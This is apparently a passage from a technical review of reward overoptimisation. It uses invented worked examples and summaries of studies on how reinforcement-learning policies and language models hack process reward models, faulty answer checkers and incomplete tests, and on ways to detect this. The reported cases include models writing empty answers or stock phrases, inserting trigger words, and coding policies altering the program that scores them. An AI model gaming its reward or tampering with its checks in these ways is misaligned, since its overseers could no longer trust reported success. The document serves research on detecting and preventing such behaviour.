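In the following invented example, four policies each average 0.70 out of 1 on their training problems. Both reward models give correct plans 0.72 on average and ordinary failed plans 0.30. Each policy attempts 200 training problems and 200 new ones.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, training problems | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
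| Checked success, training problems | 95% | 40% | 95% | 90% |
| Checked success, new problems | 94% | 38% | 45% | 84% |
| Reward, new problems | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Second model's score, training problems | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | Sound | Exploiting | Memorising | Undecided |

Policy A is sound. Its reward stays well below 1 only because the reward model gives correct plans 0.72.

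Policy B exploits the reward model. The second model gives it 0.47, as expected for a policy that solves 40% of the problems and fails in the ordinary way on the rest. Its reward is no lower on new problems, so someone who compared only the two rewards would have missed the exploitation.

Policy C has memorised its training problems. The second model can't detect this on those problems because the plans are correct. On new problems, both reward and success fall.

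Policy D is harder to judge. Its 20 failed plans on the training problems have an average score of 0.52, about halfway between the scores of ordinary failures and correct plans. They might be near misses that deserve a fairly high score, or the first signs that the policy is exploiting the reward. Its success rate is six points lower on new problems, but that could be chance.

The usual 95% margin of error for a success rate p measured on n problems is

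1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 200 problems and a success rate of 50%, this is about 7 percentage points either way. Policy B's 40% is therefore far too low to be a chance result from a policy that really solves 95%. For the difference between policy D's two success rates the margin is also about 7 points, slightly more than the difference itself. With 800 problems of each kind the margin would halve, and a six-point difference would be convincing. (Checking ten plans for each of 20 problems is no substitute for checking 200 problems, since plans for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.)

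Testing policy D on more problems would show whether it has partly memorised its training set. The remaining tests are better for finding out whether it has begun to exploit the reward.

### Compare plans with equal scores

For each problem, one samples many plans from both the initial and the trained policy, then compares only plans with nearly the same score. Suppose that among plans scoring between 0.65 and 0.75, 80% of the initial policy's reach the goal but only 50% of the trained policy's do. With 200 such plans from each policy, drawn from many problems, the margin of error on this 30-point difference is about 9 points, so a score in this range is weaker evidence after training that a plan reaches the goal.

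If training only made high-scoring plans more common, without favouring some plans over others with the same score, the success rate at each score would stay the same. A fall in that rate means that the policy has found failed plans that score well and that the initial policy rarely wrote. The comparison has to be within each problem, because otherwise the trained policy's plans at a given score might come mostly from harder problems and fail more often for that reason alone.

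The test can miss overoptimisation. Best-of-n picks plans purely by score, so it leaves the success rate at each score unchanged, even when it overoptimises. If nearly all of the initial policy's few plans with a score of 0.95 are flawed, a trained policy that writes only such plans will pass. The test also cannot be run at scores that the initial policy never reaches.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried a closely related test on language models. They fit a curve that predicts the true quality of an answer from the score of a cheap judge, using a small labelled sample from one policy. For every other policy, they label another small sample and calculate

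average of (true quality − predicted quality)

If the curve predicts 0.80 and the true quality is 0.50, the result is −0.30. A result close to 0 means that, on average, the scores correspond to the same true quality as before.

The experiment used 4,961 prompts and five policies. The curve still held for a near-copy of the original policy, a "premium" model and a policy with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, with a result of −0.31. None of these policies had been trained against the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the "true" quality, so the experiment supports the idea but doesn't test it on overoptimisation. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, for instance if the curve overrates long answers and underrates short ones.

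### Optimise harder

If the policy has not overfitted the reward, selecting its plans more strictly by reward should also raise its success rate, at least until it solves nearly every problem. Best-of-n sampling from the trained policy tests this with the least compute. For policy D, one might sample 64 plans for each problem and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If success rises from 90% towards 100%, the reward is still useful for choosing plans. If the reward rises to 0.80 but success falls, the reward model is giving its highest scores to flawed plans.

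One batch of plans is enough to estimate the results for every smaller n. Suppose a batch of four, from the highest score to the lowest, consists of a failure, two correct plans and another failure. Picking one at random succeeds half the time. There are six ways to choose two, and in three of them the higher-scoring plan is correct. There are four ways to choose three, and only one leaves out the failure with the highest score. With all four, that failure always wins:

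| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen plan is correct | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Averaging these chances over many problems gives the success curve. Gao and colleagues use such an estimator, which is less noisy than drawing a new set of candidates for every n. Very large values of n still take a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

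Some shortfall in the true reward is normal, because even random noise in the proxy reward causes one. For the normally distributed noise discussed earlier, Gao and colleagues calculate that each additional point of proxy reward brings, on average,

variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

points of true reward. One can estimate this ratio from the initial policy's plans, provided that the true reward is graded and not just pass or fail. Suppose it is 0.75. If harder optimisation raises the proxy reward by 2 points, the true reward should rise by about 1.5. If it rises by only 0.4, noise of this kind is not the whole explanation.

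Best-of-n can choose only from plans that the policy already writes with some frequency, so a good result doesn't show that further training is safe. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-12,500 corresponded to a KL divergence of 8.4, while some PPO runs exceeded 150, though the two figures were calculated differently. Training again with a weaker KL penalty is a more demanding test, but it requires another training run.

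### Move the goal

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the policy generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

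"Reach the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward in training, so further training on the same levels would not have helped, and testing on new levels of the same kind would not have revealed the failure. The failure appears only when one separates the goal from the things that usually accompany it.

The same can happen in Blocksworld. Suppose every training problem asks for a tower in alphabetical order. One can keep the starting states, ask for the reverse order, and count three outcomes:

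- The plan builds the new tower, so the policy follows the stated goal.
- The plan builds the alphabetical tower, so the policy has learned the wrong goal.
- The plan builds neither, which suggests that the change has disrupted its ability to plan.

Langosco and colleagues separate the last two outcomes formally. They calculate how probable the policy's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, and how probable it would be if it followed a fixed rule without any goal. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old position was almost certainly pursuing a goal. For a policy that got stuck after its starting position changed, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so there one counts outcomes instead.

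The count needs to be compared with a base rate, because a policy that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues measured this rate by making the coin invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained policy collected the moved coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline policy. The paper adds that even this small advantage might come from avoiding monsters better. Another training method reached 71.70%.

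It can be difficult to tell which wrong goal a policy has learned. In CoinRun, it might have been "go right" or "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the policy ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the value function trained alongside the policy was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect on those values.

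That last comparison is also a useful test of a learned reward. In the earlier example of the robot and the bookshelf, every picture of a success showed the gripper near the shelf. One can photograph the gripper near the shelf while it still holds the book, and check whether the reward drops.

Policies learned wrong goals in other games too. A policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the policy went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

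Variation during training prevents much of this. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the policy to find coins anywhere. But both the test and the remedy depend on someone thinking of the right thing to vary.

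### Read the high-scoring failures

A person can start with the plans that fail the checker but score highest under the reward model. If many of them share a flaw, such as skipping the same difficult step, the person can add that flaw to some correct plans and score them again. If the scores stay the same or rise, the reward model does not penalize the flaw or even rewards it.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A graph of the average reward would not reveal this, but a few minutes of reading the responses might. Belcamino and colleagues also read failures, though not ones selected by score, and noticed their planners going in circles.

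In a related robot experiment by Singh, Yang and colleagues, a person's answers about the highest-scoring states helped correct the reward.

Reading plans can also reveal errors in the checker. If a rejected plan looks good, the PDDL file may be wrong. But rare flaws are easy to miss. A flaw that occurs in 6% of the high-scoring failures has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50.

### Testing without a checker

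Many tasks have no checker, but some of the tests still partly work. One can compare rewards on old and new problems or use a second reward model. One can also detect when a policy has moved into a region where the reward model is unreliable, even without knowing the true reward.

One sign of overfitting is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. If five models agree on the initial policy's outputs but disagree widely on the trained policy's, at least some of their scores must be wrong. Coste and colleagues had success penalising such disagreement during training, which suggests that it would also help detect overfitting, except where all the models make the same mistakes.

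Another thing to check is how far the policy has moved from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If an earlier run with the same method began to deteriorate at a certain KL divergence, it is reasonable to look more closely when a new run reaches that value. KL divergence alone can't show whether anything is wrong, since harmless changes of wording also raise it. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while hardly raising it.

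### Looking for unusual outputs

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead measure distance between a reward model's representations of responses. They train the model to represent each response as a list of numbers that keeps information relevant to human preferences and discards as much other information as possible. They then measure how far a new response is from the initial policy's responses using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number normally varies.

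For example, suppose the initial policy's responses are centred on (0, 0), and the two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response at (1, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is typical. A response at (0, 1) is just as far away in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 10. If the initial responses follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them have a Mahalanobis distance above 3.03, so the second response is a clear outlier.

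Miao and colleagues tracked the share of responses that are outliers at this 1% level. During training against ordinary reward models, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply as the policy began to exploit the reward. They tested the link between outliers and reward hacking on four language models and 15 datasets.

The evidence for this method does not cover new or subtle kinds of reward hacking, because GPT-4 identified hacking from a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution and repetition. The method also depends on the special reward model, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's representations did not reliably indicate hacking. A policy that learns to solve planning problems its initial version always failed will also write unusual plans, so an outlier is a reason to inspect a plan but not to reject it.

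Other methods examine the policy itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared the policy's hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) for groups of eight overoptimised and eight normal responses, and found clear differences. The sample is small, and a detector would also have to work on kinds of exploitation that were not in the data used to build it.

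*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes TRACE, which measures how much reasoning effort a model needs to reach its answer, on the premise that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. TRACE detected loopholes in mathematical and coding tasks even when the model's written reasoning did not mention them, and grouping solutions by their TRACE scores helped find unknown loopholes. Applying it to planning would require accounting for easy problems, which also take little effort.

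*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) represents a solution by its gradients, which describe how training on it would change the model's parameters. It reports a relative improvement of over 25% on earlier detectors, including TRACE, in mathematics, coding and logic. (A relative improvement of 25% could mean going from 60% to 75%.)

### Asking people

Without a checker, the most direct test is to have a person judge a sample of plans. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate. A sample of the highest-scoring plans is more likely to expose exploitation, but it is best kept separate because it would give a misleading success rate.

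A person does not need to judge every plan. Landesberg and Narayan labelled 5% of their data, about 250 prompts, and used the judge's corrected scores for the rest. This was enough to rank two policies correctly 99% of the time. Without the correction, the 95% confidence intervals around the judge's average scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. However, their labels came from GPT-5, and people are likely to be less consistent.

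Coste and colleagues say that people comparing language-model responses usually agree only 60–75% of the time. Judging whether a plan works may be easier, but errors still matter. Suppose a person misjudges a quarter of all plans, good and bad alike. If the true success rate falls from 80% to 50%, the measured rate falls only from 65% to 50%. The measured drop is half the true one, so detecting it as reliably as with error-free labels would take about four times as many labels.

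## What happens when proxy rewards are optimised in mathematics and coding tasks?

In mathematics, the counterpart of a goal state is usually a final answer that matches an answer key, and in coding it is a program that passes a set of tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. To give earlier feedback, a designer can also reward each step that a process reward model approves, using a model like the ones Pisano and Navigli trained.

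None of these checks is as thorough as VAL. An answer check, for instance, does not cover the steps. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the method fails for nearly every other fraction. Rewarding the answer also reinforces this faulty method.

Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because a random guess among four options earns the reward 25% of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) warns that these lucky rewards encourage a model to keep its faulty reasoning. Adding options makes a guess less likely to be rewarded, but a model may also systematically prefer certain options. Making the questions open-ended reduces the luck, but also removes the wrong options, which show the model plausible mistakes to avoid.

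Tests cover only some of a program's behaviour. If a function is meant to return the absolute value of a number, but every test uses a positive number, a function that returns its input unchanged will pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment that expanded the tests of HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, 80-fold. Measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%.

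The closest equivalent of VAL in mathematics is a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. But Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement misrepresents the original problem, the proof may not solve that problem, just as a valid plan may not work in practice if the PDDL file leaves out a wall.

### Adding up step scores

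In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model to train three language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The reward model had narrowly beaten the previous best score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. But when they used the sum of the step scores as the return, as is usual in reinforcement learning, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30, below the initial model's 39.5.

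To see why, suppose a solution opens with three introductory remarks, followed by a correct calculation, a mistake, and a step that builds on the mistake. In this invented example, a step's return under the usual method is its own score plus all later scores:

| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Remark 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Remark 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
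| Correct calculation | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Mistake | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Step based on the mistake | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Leaving aside comparisons with other solutions, training makes steps with a positive return more probable and steps with a negative return less probable. Summing the rewards therefore makes the opening remarks more probable and the calculation less probable, including the correct part. In the real runs, the policy learned to talk about the problem without solving it.

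Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the lowest-scoring step instead. Every step up to and including that one gets its score as the return, and later steps get 0. A single mistake therefore lowers the return of every step that led to it, much as a wrong final answer would. The return also can't grow with the number of steps.

PURE approximates this by weighting each score r in proportion to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1. A score 0.5 lower than another gets about 148 times the weight, so the lowest score nearly always dominates.

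This kept training stable for more than 200 updates. It also matched the accuracy of training on checked answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in about 30% of the updates. But it only delayed reward hacking. At update 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose, the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models of general text. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the process reward model.

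The models hacked the reward by giving irrelevant replies, such as thanking the user, or empty ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's design, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows. Scoring a solution by its weakest step probably contributes, because adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. A reply containing only a harmless remark that scores 0.95 will beat a complete, correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.8.

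### Empty answers and unfinished solutions

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found that the way a reward model was trained affects both when hacking starts and what it looks like. They compared two process reward models built from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and the same collection of solutions. One learned from human labels that marked the first wrong step. The other used no human labels and learned from a language model's estimates of where the first error was most likely to be. The language model made these estimates by looking at about 13 solutions at a time.

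As judges of finished answers, the two were equally good. When each picked the best of eight answers, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.0% with the first and 60.1% with the second. As rewards for training, they were very different. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies with PURE's weakest-step scoring, three times each, for up to 532 updates:

| Policy | Reward model with human labels | Reward model without them |
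|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking within 50 updates | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred updates | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking around update 30 | Hacking around update 100 |

With the human-labelled reward model, the policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which scored about 0.65. With the other reward model, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one sensible opening step and stop. For an equation with an absolute value, it correctly named the two cases to consider but solved neither. Such openings scored between 0.94 and 0.99, which is reasonable for a single step, but the reward doesn't measure whether the solution has reached an answer.

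Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model to find out whether the labels or the training method caused the difference. They used the ordinary supervised method, but with labels that the unsupervised model had produced. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote its entire solution as one long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps but at least attempts the problem. This result suggests that the labels mattered more than the training method, although the test covered only one policy.

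### How easily process reward models can be misled

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen, under increasing pressure. Skywork's models estimate the chance of eventual success, so the last step's score counts. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, so the lowest step score counts.

They began by altering existing solutions. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the score by 0.78 on average for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork. They also paired solutions with the wrong question. The paper describes Skywork as better at detecting the mismatch, but in its summary statistics the average drop is larger for Qwen (0.32 against 0.20), so it is unclear which model does better.

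They then searched for sequences of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, these sequences raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell. Scoring a solution by its weakest step probably helps here, since raising one step's score doesn't raise the solution's score if another step's score stays low.

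Qwen's model resisted this attack, but a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. With Qwen's model as the reward, the average reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to output only a statement that it would solve the problem step by step.

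With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions to new problems reworded without changing their mathematics:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
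| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In the earlier test, rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 (with the larger Skywork model), so most of this drop seems specific to what the policy had learned. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, though, because accuracy stayed near zero.

The experiment's conditions were severe because such a small policy can solve almost no AIME problems, so training had very few correct solutions to reinforce. A policy that already solved half its problems might hack the reward later or less completely.

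### Combining step scores with checked answers

An obvious remedy is to mix in some rewards that don't come from a learned model. Cheng and colleagues gave the policy an answer check on a random 10% of the problems, alongside the process reward on all of them. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
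| Process reward, weakest step | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Answer check on all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Process reward, plus answer check on 10% | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best for all three models, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average of 53.3 depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 with the combination and 60.0 with either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged about 46 with the combination and 45 with either reward alone. All the scores come from the best saved checkpoint, so they don't reflect any damage from reward hacking later in training.

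Cheng and colleagues reported that the checked answers also kept training stable. Gadetsky and colleagues could not confirm this using the same code and checking the same share of problems (10%). With their human-labelled reward model, all three policies showed reward hacking despite the answer checks, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began hacking earlier than it did without them. They suggest that checking a larger share of problems or changing the weighting might help.

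The answer check can also fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the correct answer. These solutions passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving them a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

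Another option is to count step scores only when the final answer is correct. Empty and unfinished solutions then get no reward. But if every attempt in a group fails, the policy again has nothing to learn from, even though step scores would be most useful on those problems.

Gupta and Joshi describe VeriGate, a method in which the answer check decides the reward whenever at least one attempt succeeds, and the process reward model scores the attempts only if all of them fail. This avoided the hacking that occurred when the process reward model supplied the whole reward and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. An empty answer could still score highest when every attempt fails, but empty answers lose that advantage once the policy has found a correct solution to the problem.

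### When the answer check is wrong

The simplest remedy is to drop the learned reward and use rules alone. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, often because of notation. For example, a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. On general science questions, rules rejected about half of the correct answers.

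If the errors are random, one can easily calculate their effect. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − (false negative rate), and a wrong answer with probability equal to the false positive rate. The gap between the two averages is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

On MATH-500, one rule-based check had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J (one minus the two error rates) was about 0.90. A language model used as a judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J was 0.50. As long as J is positive, correct answers earn more on average than incorrect ones, and random errors should mainly slow training down.

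Experiments broadly agree. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the reward reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, J is zero and the policy learned nothing. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, where J is still 0.4. In a coding experiment, false positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J, which fits what Lin and colleagues found for a robot arm.

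Real checkers, however, make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by adding errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and tracked both the reward from the faulty checker and the true success rate:

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true success |
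|---|---|
| Random errors at a moderate rate | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly correct | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite word | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing the name of a programming language | Collapses to almost zero |

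A systematic false negative does little damage because the policy can learn to avoid it, in this case by changing its format. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the full reward after about 50 updates. All the answers in a group then received the same reward, so the policy stopped improving but did not get worse.

The two trigger words had very different effects. The policy learned to begin with the polite word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, because the word didn't interfere with the calculation. To use the other word, the name of a programming language, it wrote a short program and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report true success rates of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming language. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the answers containing it did not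 score far enough above the others.

The checker's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, training collapsed with a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, but only plateaued with one that accepted them on both sides and so made more errors. Presumably the one-sided rule trained the policy to shift its answers toward that side.

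An occasional exact check has limited benefit. When the exact checker was used on every tenth update, progress was delayed rather than stopping at a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second update. Even then, the policy continued to produce the trigger.

The same thing happens with checkers that nobody has tampered with. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judged the answers, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase. Some coding policies learned to alter the program that scored them, and one eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts while solving only 1.2% of the problems. In another study, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but the policy never learned to exploit them, and its success on other problems hardly changed.

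Rules are therefore a safer reward than a learned judge, mainly because their usual mistake, rejecting good answers, is hard to exploit. A small language model can recover some of those answers by reviewing only the answers that the rules reject. In one study, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%, but the study did not report how many wrong answers the reviewer accepted.

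### Random rewards that raise scores

If a coin toss decides the reward, correct and wrong answers get the same reward on average, so J is zero. Yet Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

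One proposed explanation is the clipping in GRPO. Suppose clipping limits any rise in a choice's probability to 20%. A choice with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only 11% before it reaches certainty, so the limit never affects it, but a choice with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Random rewards push both choices up and down equally often, but clipping limits the rises of the rarer one. The policy therefore shifts towards what it already does most, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a code-like style of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It finds the effect too small to provide a learning signal. It also reports gains in other model families and links them to how strong the model already is.

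Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) points out that memorisation alone doesn't explain why Qwen's accuracy was so low before training, and argues that training with meaningless rewards activates shortcuts to the memorised answers.

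Memorised problems can't easily explain the results of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). Its training prompts contained no mathematics problems, only random tokens, sometimes with an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, and the rewards were random too. With the instruction, one OLMo-2 checkpoint improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on separate test problems after 500 updates. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. The instruction apparently led the model to produce useful behaviour it was already capable of, and some of the random updates reinforced that behaviour.

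These results weaken the common argument that if accuracy rises during training, the reward must have taught the model, though they do not make random rewards a good training method. A second run with random rewards shows how much accuracy would have improved anyway. Gupta and Joshi recommend this comparison, along with using several model families and benchmarks newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

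### A warning sign about 40 steps before hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for changes in a policy that precede reward hacking. They used GRPO to train several language models on programming problems, and studied a 14-billion-parameter model in most detail. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes, and the true reward came from a complete set. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests but less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

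At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what would make them accept it. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of hacks for which all three answers received at least 4. It measures whether the policy distinguishes passing the tests from solving the task.

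| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | The policy began to judge whether programs were correct |
| 47 | It began to predict what the tests would accept |
| About 100 | Its success on the complete tests peaked at 49% |
| 103 | It began to explain the loopholes |
| 124 | The warning score passed 0.35 |
| 164 | Hacks reached 25% of its programs |

The 40-step lead depends on the 0.35 threshold, which Beigi and colleagues call descriptive, though the warning also came first with nearby thresholds. A comparison between checkpoints is more convincing. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 37% if the warning score was high and 5% if it was low.

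Someone with access to the complete tests could have noticed the problem without the warning score, since true success began to fall soon after step 100. The score would be most useful where true success is hard to check. But using it requires a collection of known hacks to ask about, and Beigi and colleagues used the complete tests to build theirs. It is unclear how well the method would work for loopholes that nobody has discovered.

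They also changed the reward at step 180, when 40% of the programs were hacks. Closing two of the loopholes moved the hacking to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85–91% of all hacks. Switching to the complete tests reduced the hack rate to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%, but the warning score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps with the complete tests, they brought back the incomplete ones. The hack rate reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

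Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that training on the true reward suppresses hacking without removing the ability to hack. But the remaining 3% hack rate may be enough to explain the speed. In a group of eight attempts, that rate gives a 22% chance of at least one hack, so training could start reinforcing hacks almost at once, whereas the initial model first had to discover them.

Finally, Beigi and colleagues removed the activity patterns linked to the three abilities from the network while it ran. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and reduced ordinary coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. However, the policy then wrote more programs that failed even the incomplete tests, so they don't consider this method a clean remedy.

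A policy can also learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, six models first learned from worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success collapsed. Filtering the worked solutions by true reward removed the problem.
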